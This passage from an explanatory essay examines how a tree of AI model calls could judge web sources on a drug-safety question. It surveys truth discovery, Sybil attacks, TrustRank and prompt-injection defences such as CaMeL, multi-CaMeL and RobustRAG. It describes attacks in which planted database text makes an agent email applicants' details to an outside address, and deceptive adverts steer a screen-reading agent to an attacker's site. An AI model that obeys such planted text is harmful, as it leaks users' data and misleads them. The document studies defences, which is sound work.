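The researchers also tried the method on 24,364 real listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They compared the results with the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. Simple voting found the right list of authors for 71 of them. Weighting shops by accuracy got 79 right, looking for copying without weighting got 83, and doing both got 87. A version that also recognised similar spellings got 89. Ten shops each seemed to have more than ten copiers, yet a vote among those ten alone found the right authors for only 58 books, so the number of shops copying a source was a poor guide to its quality.

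Weighting sources by accuracy can do harm if the program doesn't check for copying. In simulations where most sources were copiers, it did worse than simple voting. Because a source and its copies agree, the program rates them all as accurate and gives them even more weight in the next round.

The hardest test was deliberate fraud. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent, and added fraudulent ones that all gave the same false answer to a chosen question. If the fraudulent sources copied all their other answers from one leader, even 1,000 of them couldn't overturn a single true answer. If they copied only half and picked the rest at random, they looked independent, and six were enough to overturn one. Four were enough if the leader answered everything else correctly and the others copied 80% of its answers. A group of this last kind needed more than 700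 members to overturn five true answers at once.

This is encouraging for protecting a large database, but less so for the drug question, because the seller of Y needs only one falsehood. A few sites could publish accurate information about other drugs for years, perhaps copied from the regulator, and then use their good records to support the invented trial. A track record shows what a publisher knows and how it behaved when it had little to gain from lying. To predict how the publisher will behave on this question, a tree has to consider both the record and the publisher's interests.

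Yes-or-no questions also make copying much harder to detect. With only one possible false answer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. A tree should therefore compare details, such as the number of patients in the trial, as well as whether each page calls the combination safe. If five pages misspell the same researcher's name in the same way, they probably have a common origin.

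### Where the checking stops

Each check makes the tree read more outside sources. To look up who owns the seller's site, a leaf may consult a company register, whose reliability can also be questioned. If judging one source takes five others, then judging four pages takes 20 more sources, judging those takes 100, and judging those takes 500. A tree that checked every source would never finish, so it has to stop at trust anchors, as the 2018 experiment did at its list of links. People face the same limit. A chapter on trusting experts in a Reuters Institute paper for journalists (2026) is titled "You're gonna have to trust somebody".

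Truth discovery also needs a trust anchor, even though the sources judge one another and none has a special status. Agreement among the sources can't show by itself which answers are true. With yes-or-no questions, if the program swapped true and false for every answer and replaced each source's accuracy A with 1 − A, the result would fit the data exactly as well. The same records could therefore come from mostly honest sources or from mostly dishonest ones. Dong and colleagues rule out the second possibility by assuming that independent sources are more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, so their trust anchor is a rule instead of a source.

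Their formula also shows why trusting an anchor absolutely is dangerous. A source's weight grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 1, so a source with an accuracy of exactly 1 outweighs any number of others. If the tree treated the regulator as perfectly accurate, no evidence from other sources could correct the regulator's mistakes.

Goldman's eclipse example suggests a better place to stop checking. When anyone can see whether a prediction came true, the check ends with an observation instead of another person's word. For drugs, the observations would be what happened to patients. But a tree that can only read has to rely on somebody's report of what happened, and the person who asks about X and Y needs an answer before trying the combination.

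### Why the tree can't simply count publishers

The independence calculation assumes that the tree can tell whether five pages come from five publishers or one. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed how hard this is without a trusted authority. He considered peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central operator. Such systems often give the same job to several computers in case one is hostile, but this doesn't protect against what Douceur called a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as several.

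He assumed conditions that favour the defender. Every message arrives, for instance, and nobody can break the encryption. Without an authority to confirm who is who, a participant can still only test others directly or rely on participants it has already accepted. The direct tests demand something costly, such as solving a puzzle or storing a lot of data, so that one participant would struggle to pass as many. Douceur proved four results about these methods:

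- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pose as at least ρ participants.
- Unless the tests all happen at the same time, an attacker can reuse the same resources and pose as any number of participants.
- If the system accepts anyone for whom q accepted participants vouch, a group of q attackers can bring in any number of false identities.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can create about one false identity for every q honest participants. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers required, that makes 20.

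The results for peer-to-peer systems apply fairly directly to web pages. A drug company can afford many more websites than a patient who runs a blog, so a test based on cost favours the company. If a tree accepts any site that three accepted sites recommend, the company needs only three convincing sites to get all its others accepted.

Some systems avoid the problem by implicitly relying on an authority. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depends on the organisation that assigns those addresses. If that organisation changed how it assigns them, it could unintentionally weaken the network's security. A tree that counts each domain name as a separate publisher makes a similar but worse assumption, because one company can own as many domains as it likes.

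The complete solution is for a trusted authority to give each participant exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no way to ensure this, and that in practice someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which can be slow and costly. The authority must also detect and cancel lost or stolen identities. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the weakness of these networks to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

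### Starting from sources that people have checked

Search engine researchers found a way to use a trusted authority with less work, by having people check only a few sites. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes an algorithm for identifying web spam, meaning pages created to get a higher search ranking than they deserve. The algorithm selects a small set of "seed" pages, and a human expert decides which of them are good. It then spreads trust from the good pages along their links, based on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

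Trust should weaken with distance, since a long chain of links is more likely to include a careless one. If each link keeps 80% of the trust, a page one link from a seed gets 0.8 and a page two links away gets 0.64. Trust can also be split between links, because people with hundreds of links on a page usually choose them less carefully. A seed with two links then gives each target 1/2, a seed with three links gives each target 1/3, and a page that both seeds link to gets 5/6. TrustRank combines the two ideas in a formula that it applies repeatedly:

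t = αTt + (1 − α)d.

Here t lists the trust scores of all pages, and T divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to. α, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that links pass on, and d returns the rest to the good seeds.

This deals with the crudest form of Sybil attack. Because all trust starts at the seeds, a thousand planted pages that link only to one another score zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They report that fewer than 200 good seed sites could filter out spam from a significant part of the web. For the drug question, the seeds might be drug regulators, registers of clinical trials and a few medical journals.

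An attacker now needs a link from a page that already has some trust. They could post one on a good site's unmoderated message board, or build what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages that also contain hidden links to spam. For example, the seller of Y could publish an excellent dosage calculator with a hidden link to the page about the trial, then wait for hospitals to link to the calculator.

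TrustRank also checks for less than the tree needs to, because the human expert judges whether a page is spam, not whether its claims are true. An honest patient forum would pass even though its forty cheerful posts give the wrong impression. A doctor's new page with the first report of a dangerous reaction would get no trust until someone linked to it.

### What the anchors have to carry

Splitting up the question of trust helps expose the invented trial. Suppose a register lists 90% of real trials of the size the seller claims, and a search of it finds no match. That result is ten times as likely if the trial never took place, so it cuts the odds that the trial is real to a tenth of what they were. Other leaves may find that the seller owns the site and that the pages repeating the claim all link back to it. No leaf needs to understand the drugs, and the seller can't change the register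 by writing more persuasively. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models can carry out such checks reliably.

The tree can't remove the need to trust someone. It reduces a judgement about every page on the web to judgements about a much smaller number of anchors, and designers can examine 200 sites far more thoroughly than the whole web. But if every check ends at one regulator who is right 99 times out of 100, then starting from even odds, even a thousand such checks can't raise the odds that a claim is true above 99 to 1. To raise them further, the tree would need a second anchor whose mistakes are independent of the first's. An adversary also has more reason to attack an anchor than an ordinary page, because every check that ends there will repeat any error the adversary introduces.

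Someone outside the tree has to choose these anchors, or at least the rule for choosing them. For drug safety, most people would accept a regulator and a trial register. Where experts disagree about whom to trust, as on many political and moral questions, splitting the question further will show where they disagree but won't settle the disagreement. The choice also affects how quickly the tree can learn. The one forum user who described fainting may have noticed the danger before any regulator, and a tree that trusted only its anchors would ignore that post.

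All of this assumes that the nodes doing the checks keep trying to help. But a leaf has to open some pages to find out what they claim or where they got their information, and an attack input in one of those pages could make the leaf vouch for the seller, however carefully another node worded the question.

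## The case for letting sources inform answers but not give instructions

Source-checking breaks down if the seller's page can take over the leaf that opens it. To limit this risk, designers can borrow an approach from computer security. They assume that an attacker may control any node that reads outside text, and they build the tree so that such a node can do little harm. This approach doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack input or the node to resist it.

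The safety argument required every node to receive only inputs it could handle. The security approach keeps that requirement for nodes that plan and act but drops it for nodes that read sources, so its guarantees depend on what the reading nodes are allowed to pass up the tree.

### A planner that never reads the page

The software developer Simon Willison wanted an assistant that could read his email without obeying it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed two language models and a piece of ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The software, which he called the controller, runs both models and carries out the actions. Willison's example was summarising an email, and the same steps would work for the page from the seller of drug Y:

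1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the page and store it as VAR1.
2. It asks for a summary of the claims in VAR1 about taking X with Y.
3. The controller replaces the label with the text of the page and runs the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

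The privileged model sees only labels, not the content behind them, so an attack input on the page can't reach it. Nodes in Christiano's meta-execution may open a label and read its content, but here the controller never lets the privileged model do so.

A planner that sees only labels can't reason about what the pages contain. Willison therefore allowed an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, because ordinary software can check that the answer is one of them. If each leaf may answer only "harmful", "harmless" or "unclear", four leaves can send up 81 combinations (3⁴), and designers could test the planner on every one. The planner has as little to read as a low-bandwidth overseer, while each leaf can read a whole page and use everything it knows.

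This eases Dai's dilemma about large and small pieces of text, but doesn't remove it. A leaf that reads the whole journal article might notice that the heart recordings are missing, but it can't report this unless the planner provided a category for it.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the planner wastes the whole effort. The user also reads the summary, so an attacker might use it to persuade them to copy private data into the attacker's website.

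### Recording where each value came from

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design and presented a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, saying that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

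In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before any model reads the notes. The interpreter, which runs the program, tags every value with its source and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. A policy might allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any others. Bob's address is tagged as coming from the notes, which means an outsider may have chosen it.

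Willison liked that CaMeL doesn't use another model to spot attacks. If a filter catches 99% of attacks, an attacker can look for the 1% it misses, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies its rules however persuasive the text is. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who have to approve too many actions will start approving everything.

A successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), does some of the checking before the program runs. It maps every sequence in which the plan's steps could happen, then tests rules about the whole sequence. On the drug question, a rule might forbid placing a pharmacy order until the user's doctor has approved it. If a possible sequence breaks the rule, the software sends that sequence to the planner and requests a repaired plan. The method treats loops cautiously, so it can reject safe plans.

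### What a hostile document can still change

The general principle behind these designs is that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put it this way and describe six patterns that follow it. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so every pattern restricts what the agent can do. Two of the six are Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's program. The others are:

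- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A node could choose the right entry in a drug register and leave the controller to show it to the user.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything. If it plans to email the day's calendar to the user's boss, hostile text in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message.
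- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether the document is an invoice. A hostile document can pass itself off as an invoice but can't affect how other models read other documents.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply, so hostile wording in the request can't shape the reply.

### From one agent to a tree

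An amplification tree has many planners, and protecting each one separately isn't enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a small tree in which a top agent gives work to two others, one that reads a database of job applicants and one that sends messages. All three run CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the top agent both treated it as untrusted data. The top agent then put the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. Each agent treats its parent as its user, so the messaging agent's planner trusted the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

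Ordinary amplification runs the same risk at almost every step, because a node uses the answer to one subquestion to write the next one. When a leaf reports that Y doubles the level of X, its parent may ask another node how that affects the heartbeat. If the leaf's answer came from a hostile page, the next node could receive the attacker's words as a question from a trusted parent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem arises in any tree of two or more agents where one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. If that agent has a child, some user request will make it read the text and use it in an instruction to the child. If it has a parent, some user request will make the parent call it twice and put the first answer into the second instruction. Either way, untrusted text can change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can ask for such sequences of steps,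 which seems reasonable for any useful tree.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request one agent sends another into two channels. One carries the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part depends on a tool's output. The other carries outside values with their tags, which the child's program can use but its planner can't read. The researchers tested this on five language models, with 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separately protected agents had crossed from one agent to another.

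Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against calling GPT-5.5 immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have found weaknesses in every frontier model they tested.

### Fewer finished tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software, and attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. In an outside rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival defence. The people who ran this comparison were presenting SecureClaw and had to adapt CaMeL's code, so 29 may be too low. *Indirect Prompt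 Injections* (2025) found that for the median task CaMeL also needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

CaMeL reduces performance less for stronger models. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' success rate by less than one further point.

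AgentDojo may make this kind of defence look better than it is. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. Undefended models each completed between 10% and 60% of them, while CaMeL completed none with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but that means little because it completed no tasks. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice to log in before paying, which a planner can't follow if it can't read them. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each set of tasks.

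The drug question can require a change of plan too. Suppose the regulator's page includes a warning that the combination is far more dangerous for people with weak kidneys. A good researcher would go back and ask about the user's kidneys. A fixed plan won't include that step unless the planner expected to need it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. Its planner can't see the screen, so it tries to cover every case in advance by writing a branch for each situation it predicts, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, versus 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each plan went unused in a typical run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models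 without these restrictions. That is a good result for a planner that can't see the screen, but screens are more predictable than scientific findings.

Planning one step at a time doesn't solve the problem if the planner still can't see any results. *SPA* (2026) describes F-secure as working in steps but keeping untrusted results away from its planner. A compromise is to let the planner see category answers and use them to choose its next step. Outside text then influences the plan only by selecting among options the planner already had. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 1,024 different paths, and designers would have to make sure all of them are acceptable.

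### One page per node, then a vote

When several pages bear on a question, a tree can also limit how much each page counts. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which does this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from passages that a search has found. A separate model call reads each page or small group of pages, so a hostile page can corrupt only the call that reads it. A program then combines the results.

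For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. Suppose seven of ten pages lead their readers to answer that X and Y are dangerous together, and the other three lead theirs to answer that the combination is safe. If an adversary replaces one of the seven with a page of their own, the vote becomes six to four and the answer stays the same. If they replace two, the vote is tied. Each replacement takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the rival, so two replacements erase a lead of four.

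Under Xiang and colleagues' bound, the winner is certain to stay ahead if its lead among the untouched pages is larger than the number of hostile pages. With one hostile page, the untouched pages divide six to three, so the lead of three is large enough. With two, they divide five to three, and the lead only equals the number of hostile pages, so the bound no longer guarantees the result. The bound holds whatever the hostile pages contain, even if the adversary knows exactly how the system works.

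Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest". One of RobustRAG's methods extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages. With the researchers' settings for short answers, when all ten pages produce an answer, a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two of them, so a single hostile page can't add a keyword that no other page's answer contains.

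The researchers tested RobustRAG on up to 100 questions from each collection, with ten passages per question from Google. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Mistral-7B was right 81% of the time when nobody attacked. For 71% of the questions, it would provably stay right whatever an adversary put in one of the passages. With the keyword method on short-answer questions from the same collection, it was right 71% of the time without an attack and provably stayed right on 38% of the questions. These guarantees cover the worst possible passage, and two real attack methods succeeded in at most 15% of cases. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

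RobustRAG handles questions that a single passage can answer. For harder ones, Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question and protecting each part, which would turn the system into a small amplification tree. The guarantees would weaken as the tree grew. If each subquestion independently has a 71% chance of having a guarantee, all three parts of a three-part question would have one about 36% of the time (0.71³).

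The bound also depends on the search engine. Xiang and colleagues assume that an adversary can get only a few pages into the top results, and their guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten are hostile. The seller of Y can easily own five websites, so the ranking protects the vote by keeping those sites out of the top ten. This makes the search engine a trust anchor, even though no node consults it as a source.

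Later systems replace the simple vote but still need most passages to be harmless. *PRA-RAG* (2026) represents combinations of passages as points in a space of meanings and picks a centre that covers most of them. With a fifth of the passages poisoned, it answered 68% of one set of questions correctly, and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. *RAGSentinel* (2026) likewise estimates where the harmless majority of documents agree.

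A majority of sources can also be honest but wrong. In the original four pages on X and Y, only the regulator warns against combining them. A hasty reader would take the volunteer study, the patient forum and the seller's page as evidence that the combination is safe, so a majority vote would favor the wrong answer three to one, or two to one without the seller's page.

### Protecting actions and protecting beliefs

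The mechanisms divide the work of a tree in different ways:

| Mechanism | Who plans | Who reads outside text | What passes upward | What a hostile page can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | The privileged model | A quarantined model without tools | A label or a checked category | Produce a false summary or category |
| CaMeL | The privileged model, before any reading | A quarantined model | Tagged values that the planner can't see | Supply false values and choose among planned branches |
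| Multi-CaMeL | A planner at each node | A quarantined model at each node | Tagged values, separate from instructions | The same as with CaMeL |
| Map-reduce | The main agent | One model per document | A value in a fixed format | Get its own document misclassified |
| RobustRAG | A fixed program | One model call per page or group | One vote or set of keywords per call | Control its own reader's contribution |

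In every row, a false answer in the right form gets through. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with attacks they call branch steering. A deceptive advertisement made the model that reads the screen report something false. The agent then followed a branch its planner had written for a different situation, which led it to the attacker's website, even though the attack had added nothing to the plan. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, and for each they developed an attack aimed at its weaknesses.

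Actions are easier to protect than answers because designers can list the dangerous ones in advance. They can forbid emails to strangers without knowing any medicine, but they can't list every false statement about drugs. On the drug question, the user wants only an answer from the tree. If a leaf reads the seller's page and returns "harmless", the controller accepts it as a valid category and passes it on. The user may then take both drugs, even though no node has broken a rule.

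The safety argument therefore needs a stronger combination premise, because a parent now has to reach a helpful answer even when some of the answers it receives come from readers that an adversary controls.

Isolation makes that task easier. Suppose an attack input on the seller's page makes the leaf reading it report that the invented trial is real. The leaf's verdict is tagged with the page it came from, so the tree can treat it as the seller's own claim. Another leaf searches the trial register without seeing the seller's page, so the attack can't change its report that no such trial is listed.

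For this to work, the tags have to distinguish one page from another. Nikolaou and colleagues' scheme gives the same low level of trust to everything a quarantined model produces, whichever page it read. That is enough to stop an email to a stranger, but it gives the regulator's warning the same trust as the seller's claim. CaMeL's own tags can record the source of each value. The planner would need to see that source as a checked label such as "regulator" instead of a web address, because strangers choose web addresses. Somebody would still have to decide which sites deserve the label.

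## Whether splitting questions up improves judgement of facts and sources

Isolating the nodes that read outside text stops one hostile page from taking over the tree, but the tree still needs a way to judge which pages are reliable. The case for using trees to check sources rests on the assumption that many small judgements, sensibly combined, are better than the judgement of one reader who looks at everything. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption since 2020, first with human judges and then with language models.

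To judge the claim that a large trial found drugs X and Y safe together, a tree has to choose which pages to open, check the claim against their contents, and decide how far to trust their publishers. Most experiments measure only how well a system checks claims against pages. A system could be excellent at this and still accept the claim from the seller of Y, because the seller's page does contain it.

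### People who each saw one step

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had people act as narrow readers. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the goal as learning whether iterated amplification, debate and related methods are viable. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, meaning the expert was at least 90% sure either way. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims, and supported each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. The tree accepted a claim only if the judges' combined estimate was high enough at every step.

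Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the tree accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. With quotations alone, it accepted 9 of 25 true claims and 2 of 26 false ones, so adding subclaims made little difference. Both versions rejected more than half of the true claims, partly because every step had to pass. The larger trees had about four steps each, and if a sound step passes 80% of the time, all four pass only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

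These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. With three other ways of combining them, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

Under one of the rules, the tree accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Supporting quotations that called them "rich kids" and "brats" made the claim look more likely than not. The whole review made it very unlikely, since one of the activists had finished college, but the relevant details were too scattered for any 200-character quotation to convey. Dai's argument implies the same difficulty for a leaf that reads the journal article on X and Y one sentence at a time. The tree also rejected 12 true claims, and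 in six of those cases the review's support was ambiguous or indirect, sometimes spread over whole paragraphs.

The experiment shows that people who see very little can still detect some bad arguments. It doesn't show that they do better than one person who reads the review, because the experts who had read it supplied the right answers. Those experts also built the trees, so nobody with a limited view had to split up a question. Every claim was about what Ebert had written, so the judges never had to decide whether to believe him.

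### Checking facts one at a time

Language models made it cheap to check facts separately on a large scale. An early example is SAFE (Wei et al., 2024). As *CREDENCE* (2026) describes it, SAFE splits a long answer into single facts, searches Google for each one, and rates each separately. *FactAlign* (2024) followed the same procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported facts at 0.82. The two versions mostly agree, but that doesn't show that either is right. A checker that searches the web would count the seller's page as support if that page ranked highly.

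Checking each fact separately may not improve accuracy, even when the evidence is sound. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking whole claims with first splitting each claim into facts, usually two to four. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller models trained for fact-checking, but it cost two to four times as much. The paper recommended against splitting claims until doing so clearly improved accuracy.

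Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked for the reason behind such mixed results. They used a language model to split texts, searched Wikipedia or Google for evidence on each part, had a second model check each part, and combined the scores. The alternative was to search for and check the whole text at once. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so that guessing scores 50%. The results below cover sentences from Wikipedia and longer answers written by ChatGPT:

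| Text | Checking model | Whole text | Best way of splitting | Finest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. The pattern isn't perfect, since GPT-4o-mini gained two points from a moderate split, though its score on another measure fell. Their explanation is a tradeoff between easier questions and more chances to go wrong. Let A(o) be a checker's accuracy on the original text and A(d) its accuracy on the shorter parts. Let e be the chance that a bad search result spoils the check on the whole text, and E the chance that search or splitting errors spoil the divided version.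 Splitting helps when

A(d) × (1 − E) > A(o) × (1 − e).

For example, suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker that is right on 60% of whole texts and 80% of short parts improves from 57% to 68%. A strong checker with accuracies of 90% and 92% falls from about 86% to 78%. These numbers are invented, and the researchers didn't measure the two error rates separately.

They tested the prediction that longer texts benefit more from splitting. They joined between one and nine statements into a single text and had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of parts. For a single statement, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five statements, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. This is an argument against splitting every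 question in a tree as finely as possible, despite any security benefits of short inputs.

Splitting sometimes dropped a key detail or the logical link between two statements, left a pronoun with nothing to refer to, produced parts that repeated one another, or changed the original meaning. In one case, having GPT-4o review and correct the parts raised the accuracy of the finest split on ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result for whole texts. So a tree may recover much of the lost accuracy if one node checks how another divided a question, though this takes extra computation.

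More recent systems seem to split text more reliably. People who inspected 120 examples for *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking long answers about veterinary medicine, found problems in 11, mostly minor, and no omissions. Correcting the faulty splits changed the average score by only 0.006. But occasional bad splits still matter, because the final verdict can be wrong even when every part is judged correctly, as *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out.

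How far to split therefore depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers didn't always do best with the smallest possible facts, and trained a small model to choose a better level of detail. Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a checker often accepted a composite claim when the evidence supported only part of it. If the seller writes that regulators have approved both drugs and that a large trial found them safe together, a checker that treats this as one claim might accept all of it because the approvals are real.

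### Giving each part its own evidence

A leaf also needs the right evidence for its part of the question. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied 399 Twitter rumours about breaking news, divided into 1,169 subclaims. Three doctoral students marked the sentences in news articles that supported or contradicted each subclaim. The researchers then asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, whether each rumour was true or false, and varied its input.

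Without splitting, the model had an average F1 score of 0.564. The scores with splitting depended on both the evidence and the verdicts on the subclaims:

| Evidence for each subclaim | Correct verdicts supplied | No verdicts supplied | The model's own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the articles, repeated each time | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.434 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 0.627 | 0.549 | 0.596 |

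Splitting questions up clearly improved the model's performance when it received both well-chosen evidence and correct verdicts. With repeated articles and its own verdicts, the model did far worse than without splitting. On another collection covering many subjects, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

Even the best result is modest, given that the model already had the information about which parts of each rumour were true. Stronger models would probably do better, but the experiment directly tests the assumption behind the combination premise.

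Akhter and colleagues also argue that a leaf does less harm by answering "unverified" than by guessing. One of their checkers was clearly worse than Qwen at judging subclaims but answered "unverified" more than twice as often. When people chose the evidence, the final score was 0.584 with this checker's verdicts, close to the 0.596 with Qwen's. This is weak support for cautious leaves, because the result varied widely between runs and the cautious checker also missed nearly all the false subclaims.

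### One reader for each document

The evidence in these experiments might be incomplete or irrelevant, but it wasn't deliberately false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) added false documents. Its RAMDocs collection has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. Some questions have several right answers, such as when Michael Jordan was born, because a basketball player and a professor share that name. The researchers replaced the right answer in some documents with a plausible wrong one, and added other documents that were irrelevant or of low quality.

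The MADAM-RAG system resembles a small tree. One agent reads each document and answers the question using only that document. A separate aggregator model compares the answers and writes a summary, which the agents can use to revise their answers in up to two further rounds. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no false one.

FaithEval is an existing test with false documents and one right answer per question. Llama 3.3 70B got 27.3% right when it read all the documents in one prompt, and 43.1% with MADAM-RAG. Two other models gained 17.5 and 19.2 percentage points. On RAMDocs, which also has ambiguous questions and irrelevant documents, the gains were only 1.8 to 5.8 points, and no model exceeded 34.4%.

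Most of the gain on FaithEval seems to come from reading the documents separately and comparing the answers. For Llama, the extra rounds of debate accounted for only 5.3 points of the 15.8-point gain. Separate reading also helped keep right answers that few documents supported. When one right answer appeared in three documents and another in only one, a single reader was more likely to drop the second. That matters for X and Y, where only the regulator gives the warning and three other pages seem to disagree with it. MADAM-RAG still did worse as the number of false documents grew, though it did better than the alternatives.

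The comparison doesn't hold computation constant. With an average of 5.5 documents and three rounds, MADAM-RAG makes up to about 20 model calls per question, while the single reader makes one. A single reader given the same amount of computation to reread the documents and check its answer might close some of the gap.

Documents from real websites may be harder to compare. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a similar design for conflicting evidence in Chinese and English. The system did better than a single model call on documents written to a template, but simple hand-written rules could extract every answer from those documents correctly. When the researchers rewrote the documents in more natural language, the system did worse than the single call because its readers made too many mistakes extracting what each document claimed.

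RAMDocs is also a weaker test of judging sources than it may appear. The researchers created its falsehoods by swapping names or other details, not by inventing dishonest publishers with a history and interests. The aggregator has to reject these falsehoods using contradictions between documents or what the model already knows. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini answered 31% of questions correctly from memory, but only 21% when it read all the documents at once. Memory would help less with the seller's trial, because a model can't conclude that a trial didn't happen just because it has never heard of it.

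### Planted pages and early stopping

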